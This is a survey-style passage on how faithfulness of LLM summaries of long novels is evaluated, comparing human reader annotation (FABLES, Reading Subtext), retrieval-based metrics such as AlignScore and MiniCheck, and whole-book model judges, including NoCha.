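The readers had the full text and a keyword search, so they didn't have to rely on memory alone. They earned $200 per book for about 11 hours of work, or roughly $18 an hour. With about 120 claims per book, they spent between five and six minutes on each claim, including the comments. Finding evidence probably took much of that time. Locating the relevant passages was the slowest part in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), where two people checked each sentence of a summary.

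The human grading cost $5,200 in total, or $40 per summary. A proofreader's coherence annotation had cost $15. Kim and colleagues considered $40 too expensive for routine use while developing a model. They also tried model judges, but none detected false claims reliably.

### How far readers agreed

Most claims in *FABLES* have a label from only one person, because it is hard to find two people who have read the same new book. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two books, and the two readers' labels matched on 91.3% of 115 claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

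This is good agreement by the usual standards, but the readers still labeled about 10 of the 115 claims differently. In the whole dataset, readers labeled about 8% of claims unfaithful, which would be about 9 out of 115. There were therefore about as many disagreements as expected unfaithful claims, so small differences between models could depend on who read which book.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether readers were consistent with themselves. Across five books, they found 46 pairs of equivalent claims, with one claim in the first summary a reader graded and the other in the last. The reader gave both claims the same label in every pair. This makes careless labeling unlikely, but a reader who misremembered the plot could still give the same wrong label both times.

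### Results by model

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

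Claude 3 Opus was clearly the most faithful, but it also had the largest chunks, so the table doesn't separate the quality of the model from the effect of chunk size. Larger chunks alone didn't guarantee better results, since GPT-4 Turbo had larger chunks than GPT-4 but did no better. Claude's percentages also leave out two books. It declined to merge its partial summaries of these because one of them described the pages at the back of the book instead of the story. Including those books raises its share of unfaithful claims from 2.1% to 3.9%, which is still the lowest.

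If one error makes a summary unfaithful, only four of the 130 summaries pass, because readers labeled every claim faithful in just those four (a footnote in the paper says five). Two were by GPT-3.5 Turbo, one was by GPT-4 Turbo and one by Mixtral. None was by Claude 3 Opus, even though it led by 12 percentage points on average. Four summaries are too few to rank the models, but vagueness may have helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, since a vague claim is harder to get wrong. Readers complained of vague or generic statements in 38.5% of its summaries and in none of Claude's.

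The label for partial support also affects the comparison. GPT-4 had fewer unfaithful claims than GPT-4 Turbo but more partially supported ones, and the two labels together cover about 20% of each model's claims. Readers did not always distinguish between the labels in the same way. One claim about R.F. Kuang's *Yellowface* says the narrator meets another writer and feels admiration, intimidation and self-doubt. The reader called it unfaithful because the narrator shows no admiration, but someone else could have chosen partial support.

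### What the false claims were about

Kim and colleagues classified 205 unfaithful claims, after leaving out 42 with unclear explanations. A claim could belong to more than one type.

| Type of claim | Share | Example of a false claim | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman Kitt's father is pressing him to join the family business | His father bribes people to get him his dream job |
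| Event | 31.5% | A dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript | She never confronts her |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | A man becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous | He becomes a suspect because he abused his ex-girlfriend |
| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The story is non-linear, with flashbacks and alternate worlds | The story is mostly linear |
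| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | A woman feels guilty about a friend's death | She doesn't feel guilty |

They also looked at what was needed to refute each claim. Direct evidence was enough for 36.8%. One summary described a retired spy as having "a brief affair" with a doctor, while in the book the two were married. Another 50.2% required indirect reasoning. For example, a summary of Emma Cline's *The Guest* claimed that Alex and Jack bond over shared experiences. No sentence in the novel directly contradicts this, so the reader rejected the claim by comparing Jack's privileged home with the little that the book reveals about Alex's life.

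This category also includes claims that the reader rejected because nothing in the book supports them. It is hard to show that something never happens by quoting a passage, and someone who has read the whole book can judge this much better. Another 7.2% of the false claims depended on subjective judgment, such as whether a character makes any real effort to face his past.

The remaining 5.7% required information from outside the book. For example, one summary called Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* the first book in its series. It is the second, but that information isn't in the novel's text. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* has a separate label for statements that a grader can verify only by combining the source with outside knowledge, distinguishing them from statements that the source contradicts.

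Someone who hasn't read the book often can't tell from the quotations that readers supplied whether a label is right. Readers backed up every part of their reasoning with evidence for only a little over half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed, and the quoted passages tend to say "he" or "she" where the claim has a name. Checking a label may therefore require another reader of the same book.

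### Asking the author

*Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had writers grade summaries of their own unpublished stories, because authors know their stories better than any reader and an unpublished story can't be in a model's training data. Nine writers, eight of them with a writing degree, contributed 25 stories and graded summaries by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B. They received $50 per story and needed about 5 to 10 minutes to grade its summaries. The researchers took 60 to 90 minutes because they had to read the story first.

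The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis (how well it interpreted the story's themes). The table gives the share of summaries that received a 4.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Coherence | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| Claude 2.1 | 39% | 30% | 59% | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B | 12% | 8% | 32% | 20% |

After rating the summaries, seven of the writers marked 104 faithfulness errors in them, most often about what characters did (39) or felt (23), and another 104 interpretations that the stories didn't support. Many of the mistakes were about things that a story only implies. In one story, the words "The cold settled into me" mean that the narrator dies on a mountain, but the model wrote that the narrator decided to stay there. All three models also scored lower on the ten stories with unreliable narrators.

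The marks directly test the whole-summary ratings. A faithfulness rating of 4 meant that everything in the summary was correct, but the writers then marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in the summaries they had rated 4. Summaries rated 3 had about as many (0.87), while those rated 1 had 3.33. Even writers grading summaries of their own work let single errors pass when they gave an overall rating. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation without relying on model judges.

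BooookScore gave the three models almost the same average (0.95, 0.93 and 0.93), although the writers found Llama 2's summaries noticeably less coherent. The score did not correlate significantly with the writers' coherence ratings.

This method would be hard to extend to books. The stories averaged 4,327 tokens, about 1/28 the length of a book in *FABLES*, and few novelists have several finished but unpublished novels that they would share with AI companies. Each story had only one grader, so Subbiah and colleagues could not measure agreement between graders. An author may also mark a summary down for missing a meaning that is clear only to the author.

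### What a list of claims loses

Claim-by-claim scores treat a summary as a list of separate statements of equal importance. Wrongly saying that Marta sells the farm counts as much as getting the color of the ferry wrong. Krishna and colleagues list equal weighting among the limitations of their method. The older Pyramid method gives more weight to statements that appear in several reference summaries, but a newly published novel usually has none.

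A summary can also present true claims in the wrong order. If Marta takes the ferry to the mainland before she discovers the forged signature, a summary that reverses the two events makes it seem that she leaves because of her uncle's fraud. In their general comments, the readers in *FABLES* complained about chronology in 33% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 62% of Mixtral's. Labeling claims one at a time misses this problem unless a claim mentions the order. One reader wrote that most claims in a GPT-4 summary were true, but that nobody could understand the summary without having read the book.

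Checking a summary claim by claim also misses its emphasis, since every sentence can be true even if the summary dwells too long on one part of the book. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) measured emphasis by matching each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes and counting the sentences per chapter. It compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the models put more emphasis on the ends of the novels.

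The results are somewhat uncertain because a model did the matching, with an F1 of 80% on four novels that two people had matched by hand. The novels are also out of copyright and probably familiar to the models, and half of the model summaries came from prompts that gave only the title and author. The choices of Wikipedia's editors are only one possible standard for what deserves emphasis. But the method can detect a bias toward endings, which the percentage of faithful claims doesn't show.

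The list of claims still includes themes, but these are difficult to check. One reader in *FABLES* knew immediately whether it was true that a novel "grapples with the scars of colonialism", but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another said that the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. Readers could refute 47% of false claims about events with direct evidence, but only 17% of false claims about a book as a whole. A study that counts only claims with a supporting quotation will penalize summaries that discuss what a book means.

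Splitting a summary into claims is most likely to lose its tone. Readers in *FABLES* worked from the claims and the book, so they did not grade the summary's prose. The sentences GPT-4 skipped during splitting were usually ones like "The narrative unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters." Kim and colleagues reasonably considered these omissions minor. But a summary can get the mood of a book wrong without stating anything false. One of the writers in *Reading Subtext* objected that a summary ended on contentment when the story ended on contemplation. Readers can catch this kind of mistake by marking errors on the summary itself, but they may miss it when checking a list of plot claims.

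### Newer models

The percentages in *FABLES* describe models from early 2024, and recent human studies of summaries of long fiction have used other methods. Liu and colleagues, whose study included GPT-5.4, had raters score each summary as a whole. Agreement on faithfulness across their 300 samples from Chinese web novels was high for this kind of rating, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74.

Strict selection helps explain this consistency. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test that compared their ratings with an expert's, and Liu and colleagues later excluded anyone whose ratings differed too much from the others'. Whole-summary ratings can therefore be consistent if the graders are carefully chosen and monitored. But graders can agree on a score of 4 and all miss the same false sentence, so consistency doesn't show that they caught every error. The ratings also don't measure how many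 claims in a summary by GPT-5.4 are false.

For *LongNovel*, two people checked 204 summaries of novels and book chapters, with sources of up to about 100,000 tokens. They compared a faithful and an unfaithful summary side by side with the source, and their agreement on which summaries contained errors was 0.902. This is easier than the task in *FABLES*, because checkers can look at where the two versions differ. Models had also deliberately inserted many of the errors into human-written summaries. The high agreement suggests that the test's labels are reliable, but not that people would find the same errors if they saw only one summary.

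## Checking claims against retrieved passages

Human readers are too slow and expensive for routine use, so researchers have built metrics that estimate automatically whether a source supports a statement. Many of these metrics use small language models that can take in only a few pages at a time, so the software cuts off the rest of a long source. *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) reports that this removes over half of a long document on average. A true claim about the end of a novel would then appear to have no support.

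One method is to search the whole source for the passages most similar to each sentence of the summary, then check the sentence against only those passages.

### Retrieving, scoring and averaging

The method has five steps:

1. Software splits the source and the summary into sentences.
2. A model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.
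3. For each summary sentence, the software picks the K source sentences with the most similar embeddings. Bishop and colleagues set K to 3.
4. It widens each of these to a short passage by adding w sentences on either side. Bishop and colleagues set w to 1, which makes passages of three sentences.
5. A scorer, M, rates how well each passage supports the summary sentence.

One supporting passage is usually enough to show that a statement is true, so each summary sentence s keeps the highest score it gets from any of its passages p:

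support(s) = max[M(s, p₁), M(s, p₂), …, M(s, p_K)]

The score for a summary of m sentences is the average:

summary score = [support(s₁) + support(s₂) + … + support(s_m)] / m

Many existing metrics can serve as the scorer. Five appear repeatedly in tests on long sources:

- BARTScore calculates how likely BART, a language model from 2019, would be to write the summary sentence after reading the passage.
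- SummaC, by Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), applies an entailment model to pairs of sentences and combines the results. SummaC-ZS combines them by a fixed rule, while SummaC-Conv has learned how to combine them.
- AlignScore, which Ou and Lapata used on novels, is a model trained on entailment, question answering and summarization.
- UniEval grades by having a model answer questions about the summary, and also covers coherence, fluency and relevance.
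- MiniCheck is a small model trained to label a sentence as supported or unsupported. Its 7-billion-parameter version can take in 32,000 tokens.

Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore to score 15 summaries of medical articles. This took 8 seconds when they checked each summary sentence against three passages and 134 seconds when they checked it against every sentence of the source. The longer search did not improve agreement with human ratings. Its Kendall's tau was 0.575, compared with 0.610 for three passages, on a scale where unrelated rankings get 0. Other values of K and w made little difference.

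These agreement figures are limited because the human annotators did not read the articles. For each summary sentence, they saw two snippets that software had picked by the same kind of embedding search that the metric uses. If the search missed a relevant passage, the annotators and the metric both missed it. In one published example, the annotator accepted a summary sentence stating that a gene was present in 98% of bacterial samples, but the snippet containing that figure describes another team's study.

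Bishop and colleagues also tested the metric on 40 summaries from Krishna and colleagues' study, whose annotators considered the whole article. Its tau fell from 0.61 to 0.29, compared with 0.22 for BARTScore without retrieval and 0.26 for ROUGE-2. These annotators also agreed with each other less, which may explain some of the drop.

The search is harder in a novel. The articles averaged 124 or 249 sentences, depending on the collection, while a 90,000-word novel has about 6,000 if its sentences average 15 words, so three sentences are 0.05% of the source. Novels also often refer to characters as "he" or "she" where a summary gives their names, which may make the right passage harder to find.

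### A false claim that passes and a true claim that fails

Even when the search finds the right passages, taking the highest score can give the wrong answer. Suppose the summary of the novel about Marta says that she sells the farm to her uncle Joren. The search returns three passages, and the scorer rates their support for the claim from 0 to 1:

- On page 60, a notary tells the neighbors that Marta has sold the farm to Joren (0.94).
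- On page 75, Joren moves into the farmhouse (0.40).
- On page 260, Marta discovers that someone forged her signature on the deed (0.05).

support = max(0.94, 0.40, 0.05) = 0.94

The false claim passes because the notary's statement supports it and the formula leaves out the later passage that overturns it. Taking the lowest score instead would catch this error but also reject most true claims, because a search usually returns some irrelevant passages.

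Averaging over sentences then makes single errors hard to see. If the summary has nine other sentences that each score 0.90, its average is 0.904. If the scorer had correctly given the false sentence 0.05, the average would have been 0.815, which still looks good.

A summary can also be misleading even when every sentence in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes a test made of true statements arranged into false stories. Both model judges and metrics that check facts one at a time scored below 65% on AUC-ROC, a measure on which random guessing scores 50%.

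The method can also reject a true claim if the evidence is spread across the book. Suppose the summary says that the lawyer who defends Marta's brother witnessed the forged deed. On page 90, the witness has a horseshoe-shaped scar on his wrist. On page 310, the lawyer rolls up his sleeve and has the same scar. The scorer gives the two passages 0.35 and 0.20, and an unrelated third passage 0.05:

support = max(0.35, 0.20, 0.05) = 0.35

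With a cutoff of 0.5, the claim fails, although a scorer that received both passages together might give it 0.90. Raising K doesn't help, because the scorer still rates each passage alone. Longer passages would help only if a single passage stretched over 220 pages. A grader could instead put all the retrieved passages into one prompt, but Kim and colleagues found that a model judge given passages this way did not reliably detect false claims in *FABLES*.

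In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) report direct evidence of this second kind of failure. They ran the same 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model twice on human-labeled claims, once with whole documents and once with pieces of about 500 words. With pieces, the model accepted 6% fewer claims on average, rejecting more of the unsupported claims but also more of the supported ones.

Godbole and Jia then looked at claims whose word pairs did not all appear in the same piece of the document, a sign that the evidence was scattered. On 8 of 11 datasets, splitting the document changed the label from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of these claims. It consistently changed fewer than 5% of labels from unsupported to supported.

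### Do harmless edits change the score?

If a metric measures faithfulness, rewording a summary without changing its meaning should leave the score about the same. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, ACL, July 2026) tested this on six metrics: BARTScore, AlignScore, UniEval, MiniCheck and both versions of SummaC.

The test used human-written summaries of 260 science fiction stories (averaging about 6,100 tokens), 351 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (about 10,800), and 100 sets of computer science papers (about 14,700). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, edited each summary in seven ways. It paraphrased the summary, simplified it, replaced words with synonyms, reduced the variety of its vocabulary, shortened it, reworded it with negations, or added an unrelated sentence from the source. *Do Automatic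 Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) had tried most of these edits on short documents.

The changes were largest for the court judgments. The table gives average scores for four of the edits.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
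| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore and SummaC-Conv by about a quarter to a third, although it should not affect faithfulness. A developer who compared two summarization systems with AlignScore could therefore mistake a difference in style for a difference in accuracy. Adding an unrelated sentence raised five of the six scores. The summaries of judgments are only about four sentences long on average, so one copied sentence with a high score noticeably raises the mean score.

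The drop in scores after negation is probably often correct, although Mujahid and colleagues count it as a weakness of the metrics. The edit is supposed to preserve meaning, for example by changing "expensive" to "not inexpensive", but in their published example GPT-4o changed a statement that certain models learn from observations into one that they don't. When they compared the edited summaries with the originals, an entailment model flagged 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. No human checked the edits. If many of the negated summaries are in fact false, the metrics to worry about are those whose scores hardly changed, such as AlignScore, which rose from 0.18 to 0.20 on the stories.

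Mujahid and colleagues rate MiniCheck and UniEval as the most robust metrics. MiniCheck's result seems to depend on having the whole document, which its long context window allowed. It gave the original story summaries an average score of 0.56 in the test of edits, where it had the whole document, but only 0.11 to 0.19 when it worked from retrieved passages. People wrote these summaries, so most of their sentences are presumably true, and MiniCheck was probably rejecting many true statements when it used retrieved passages.

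Wider passages raised most scores. For court judgments, the AlignScore for the same summaries rose from 0.36 with single source sentences to 0.52 with one sentence added on each side and 0.64 with two. SummaC-Conv scores stayed between 0.33 and 0.34. Higher scores for human-written summaries are probably more accurate, but the study had no human labels to confirm this. AlignScore results from two studies aren't comparable unless both added the same number of surrounding sentences.

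Mujahid and colleagues also examined general claims, whose evidence may be scattered across the source. They measured how general a claim is by its average similarity to all n sentences d of the source:

similarity(s) = [cos(s, d₁) + cos(s, d₂) + … + cos(s, dₙ)] / n

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. A claim that Marta's family keeps betraying her would resemble many scenes a little, while a claim that she takes the ferry would closely match one or two. Claims that more closely resembled the rest of the source tended to score lower for court judgments and, to a lesser degree, stories. AlignScore and BARTScore fell most. For the computer science papers, many scores rose instead, possibly because several papers repeated the same finding.

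Mujahid and colleagues interpret the lower scores as lower reliability. This is plausible because a general claim often needs support from several passages. But without human labels, they could not rule out that the general claims were less accurate.

Godbole and Jia did have human labels, and their results support the concern about wording. The metrics they tested often rejected true claims that shared few word pairs with the source. In summarization and long-form question answering, the metrics caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with the source. Such metrics may therefore miss the error when a summary copies a sentence from the novel but swaps Marta and Joren.

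### Splitting the source or using all of it

Retrieval is optional for models with long context windows. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) combines eight human-labeled datasets into a benchmark, LongFormFact, to test whether these models should read the whole source. The sources include news, scientific articles, government reports, meetings and short stories. Their average lengths range from about 770 to 7,600 words, far shorter than a novel.

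Wan and colleagues provided each source either whole or split into its natural parts, such as the articles in a news collection or the sections of a scientific paper. GPT-4o or MiniCheck then labeled the summary sentences against each part. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of the labels for whole summaries. Where the source was split, a summary's score is the mean of its sentence scores.

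| How the source is used | GPT-4o | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source at once | 64.1% | not tested |
| Natural parts, highest score | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Natural parts, average score | 59.9% | 58.1% |
| Natural parts, lowest score | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| Fixed-length pieces, highest score | not in the main test | 62.3% |

GPT-4o did best with the whole source, but by less than a point. Three of the eight datasets had no natural parts, so their sources stayed whole in every condition. On the other five, GPT-4o averaged 62.1% with the whole source and 61.0% with the highest score. A small specialized model did almost as well as GPT-4o, but neither was good. GPT-4o's results with the whole source ranged from 52.2% on news to 80.1% on medical articles.

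The highest score works better than the average because a summary sentence often draws on only one part of the source. Wan and colleagues give the example of five documents with no overlap and a summary with one true sentence about each. Each sentence has support in only one document, so averaging over documents gives the summary 20%, while taking the highest score for each sentence gives it 100%.

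The best way to combine a summary's sentence scores is less certain. When each sentence was given its highest score over the parts, GPT-4o reached 63.3% using the mean over sentences, 62.5% using the lowest sentence score and 58.6% using the highest. The lowest sentence score worked much better than the mean for scientific articles from arXiv (68.8% against 55.6%) but much worse for news (44.6% against 60.0%). Annotators had labeled the arXiv summaries sentence by sentence but rated the news summaries as a whole. People who rate whole summaries can overlook single errors, as Zhang and colleagues found, and this could explain the difference, though two datasets can't establish this.

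In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) suggest replacing the plain average of sentence scores. They found that factual errors are more common in complex sentences, and they improved several existing metrics by using the structure of the text both to divide the source and to combine the scores. In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman (2025) also report that fine-grained continuous scores can be more reliable on long documents, which is a reason not to give every sentence a yes-or-no score.

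A model judge's answer can depend on the order of the documents, which is one reason to divide the source. Wan and colleagues moved the documents most similar to the summary to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt. On news collections, where the original order was random, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 52.2% to as much as 60.0%. The changes on four other datasets were between 2.4 and 6.0 points. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend checking each document separately and keeping the highest score, which avoids the problem but can't combine evidence from two documents.

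Their results for fixed-length pieces are harder to interpret. On six of the datasets, GPT-4o averaged 59.4% with the whole source, 59.6% with pieces of 1,024 tokens, and only 49.6% with pieces of 4,096 tokens. Splitting can't fully explain the drop. The meeting transcripts average 1,253 words, so most should fit into one 4,096-token piece. Yet GPT-4o scored 50.3% on them in that condition, compared with 60.7% when it checked summary sentences against the undivided transcripts.

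### Older metrics against model judges

Wan and colleagues found little difference between a specialized metric and GPT-4o. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences, some in favor of metrics from 2020 and 2021. It compared 14 automatic metrics with three model judges and with panels that combined the judges' ratings. For long documents, it used human ratings of 12 systems' summaries of 17 arXiv articles and 17 government reports. The table gives Kendall's tau with the human ratings.

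| What people rated | Best older metric | Best judge or panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, arXiv | 0.70 (SummaC-Conv) | 0.40 (majority vote) |
| Coverage, arXiv | 0.58 (BLANC) | 0.53 (majority vote) |
| Accuracy, government reports | 0.52 (SummaC-ZS) | 0.66 (a 32-billion-parameter model) |
| Coverage, government reports | 0.58 (SummaC-Conv) | 0.02 (average of the judges) |

A variant of one judge scored 0.36 on coverage for government reports, still below SummaC-Conv. The older metrics therefore led on three of the four measures, and a judge led on the fourth, accuracy for government reports.

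The correlations appear to compare the average scores of the 12 systems, which form 66 pairs. With a tau of 0.70, a metric ranks 56 of the pairs in the same order as people do, and with a tau of 0.40, it ranks 46 that way. With so few systems, this difference of ten pairs could shrink considerably in another sample. SummaC's result on coverage may also be partly a coincidence, since SummaC checks only faithfulness.

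Nguyen and colleagues attribute the judges' results to the length of the sources, which they give as about 27,000 words. That figure is probably in characters. Their arXiv and government report labels come from *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, by Koh, Ju and colleagues. Wan and colleagues took their labels for both from the same paper, and they report that the arXiv articles average 4,806 words. Sources of that length would fit easily into the judges' context windows.

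The choice of judges is a more likely explanation. Nguyen and colleagues used open models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models of 2026, and asked them to rate each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities at once. SummaC compares individual sentences, so it may detect local errors that a weak model misses when rating the whole summary.

The two studies also differ in that Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a metric ranks systems correctly, while Wan and colleagues tested whether it labels individual summaries correctly. A metric can rank systems well even if it labels many summaries incorrectly. Metrics with the same balanced accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy on one dataset, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported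 ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse.

The two studies have similar accuracy results on the two collections they share. With sentence scores averaged and the highest score taken over parts, MiniCheck beat GPT-4o given the whole source on arXiv articles (62.3% against 57.6%), but GPT-4o did better on government reports (61.6% against 55.1%). Nguyen and colleagues also found the specialized metric ahead on arXiv and a judge ahead on government reports. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies may therefore come from their choice of datasets.

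The judge's task also matters. In *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same research group had a model write questions and answers based on the summary, then answer the questions again from the source. Software compared the two sets of answers. For factual consistency on long documents, this method reached a tau of up to 0.683. On arXiv, SummaC-Conv reached 0.70, and the group's best panel had reached 0.40 by rating whole summaries.

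## Model judges that read the whole source

A judge that sees only retrieved passages can miss the page that disproves a claim. With a model that has a long context window, a grader can instead put the entire novel into one prompt with a single claim from the summary and ask whether the claim is true.

The main objection to this method is that it is circular. Researchers have models summarize novels partly to find out how well the models understand very long texts, and a judge needs the same understanding to grade the summaries. If models can't follow a 120,000-token plot, nobody should trust their grades, and if they can, researchers have less to learn from the test.

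The problem is worse when the summarizer and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose a notary in the novel about Marta falsely tells the neighbors that she sold the farm, and a model's summary reports the sale as fact. If the same model then reads the novel to judge the summary, it will probably make the same mistake and approve the claim.

The usual defense of model judges is that checking one claim is easier than writing a summary. A summarizer has to follow every character and decide what matters, while a judge only has to look for evidence about a single statement. This is plausible, but the model that wrote a false claim had also read the book, so the errors that reach the judge tend to be ones that models accept as true.

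### Judges on the claims from *FABLES*

Kim and colleagues tested the reply on claims that their readers had already labeled. They chose seven books of less than 125,000 tokens and kept only the claims labeled faithful (654) or unfaithful (69), because the other two labels were more subjective. A model judge then labeled each of the 723 claims in five set-ups:

- GPT-4 Turbo received the claim and no evidence.
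- GPT-4 Turbo received the quotations that the human reader had copied out.
- GPT-4 Turbo received five passages of up to 256 tokens. BM25, a keyword search that favors rare words, picked them from the book.
- GPT-4 Turbo received the whole book.
- Claude 3 Opus received the whole book.

Kim and colleagues published F1 scores for each label. The last two columns show roughly how many claims each judge flagged, calculated from those scores and the totals of 69 and 654.

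| Evidence and judge | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful | False claims caught (of 69) | True claims wrongly flagged (of 654) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 | 55 | 534 |
| Readers' quotations, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 | 57 | 315 |
| Keyword search, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 | 41 | 219 |
| Whole book, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |
| Whole book, Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 | 41 | 31 |

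Without evidence, GPT-4 Turbo rejected most claims, true or false. A judge that rejected all 723 claims would have an F1 of 0.174 on unfaithful claims, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.167. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo did not already know the books, which is a good sign for the test.

The judge rejected many true claims when it was given only short evidence. With the readers' quotations, it rejected almost half of them, probably because a quotation that convinces someone who has read the book can be unclear without the rest of the text. With passages from the keyword search, it caught as many false claims as Claude 3 Opus did with the whole book, but it wrongly rejected seven times as many true ones.

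Giving the judge the whole book clearly worked best, but even Claude 3 Opus missed 28 of the 69 false claims. It judged 91.8% of all claims correctly, while a judge that approved every claim would have scored 90.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, also given the whole book, scored below that, at 87.7%.

Both whole-book judges also missed every false claim in Claude 3 Opus's summaries. There were very few such claims, and Kim and colleagues warn against reading much into scores for individual summarizers. Still, anyone who grades a good summary has the same task of finding a few plausible errors made by a strong model.

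Kim and colleagues found that 23.1% of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes involved information outside the narrative, 20.5% involved common-sense judgments, and 12.8% came from confusing characters. They recommended claim checking itself as a hard test of long-context understanding. This supports the objection that using a model as a judge is circular, because it would mean using one unsolved long-context task to score another.

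The method also required a lot of computation. If the judge rereads a 120,000-token book for each of a summary's 24 or so claims, it processes about 2.9 million tokens per summary.

### When the total looks right

A judge with these error rates can report a believable number of errors and still be wrong about many of the claims. Take a judge that catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones, which is close to Claude 3 Opus's performance. If 69 of 723 claims are false, it flags:

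0.60 × 69 + 0.04 × 654 = 41 + 26 = 67 claims

The judge missed 28 of the 69 false claims and wrongly flagged 26 true ones. Its total of 67 flagged claims is close to the correct count only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out.

Now suppose a better summarizer makes only 14 false claims in 723. That is about 2%, similar to the share that readers found in Claude 3 Opus's summaries. The same judge flags:

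0.60 × 14 + 0.04 × 709 = 8 + 28 = 36 claims

The judge now raises 36 flags, more than twice the actual number of errors, and 28 of them are false alarms. The better summarizer made 80% fewer errors than the first but received only 46% fewer flags, so the judge ranks the two correctly but understates the difference. A developer trying to fix the flagged claims would find that more than three quarters of them were fine.

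If the judge's error rates are known, a grader can correct the total:

estimated false claims = (flagged claims − 0.04 × all claims) / (0.60 − 0.04)

With 36 flags out of 723 claims, this gives 13 false claims, close to the true 14. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were not 4%, the estimate from the same flags would change to about 25 at 3% and zero at 5%. Even a check on 654 true claims, as in *FABLES*, measures a 4% rate only to within about 1.5 percentage points. As summaries improve, graders need to measure the false-alarm rate more precisely.

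### NoCha: true and false claims in pairs

Few of the claims in *FABLES*, which came from model-written summaries, were false. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) built NoCha, a larger and more balanced test. It has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, which average 127,324 tokens. Four of the books are classics, and the rest came out in 2023 or 2024. For each pair, someone who had read the book wrote a true claim and then changed it into a false one about the same event or character.

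An example on the NoCha website comes from Robert Jackson Bennett's novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character named Nusis can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is actually a cure for a poison.

The judge receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. A judge that always answered "false" would label half of the claims correctly but no pairs, and random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Pairs also expose lucky answers. For one murder mystery, a model's explanation for one claim correctly cited the narrator's early hints about how the first victim dies, but its explanation for the other claim in the pair stated that there were no such hints.

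To measure human performance, Karpinska and colleagues had new readers label 152 claims about six of the books. Their labels matched the original ones on 148 claims (97.4%). This percentage is for single claims, so it isn't directly comparable with the models' scores for pairs. But if the 152 claims formed 76 pairs, the four disagreements would leave at least 72 pairs (95%) fully correct.

The table shows the results for the six proprietary models of 2024 and for GPT-4o with passages from a keyword search.

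| Judge | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
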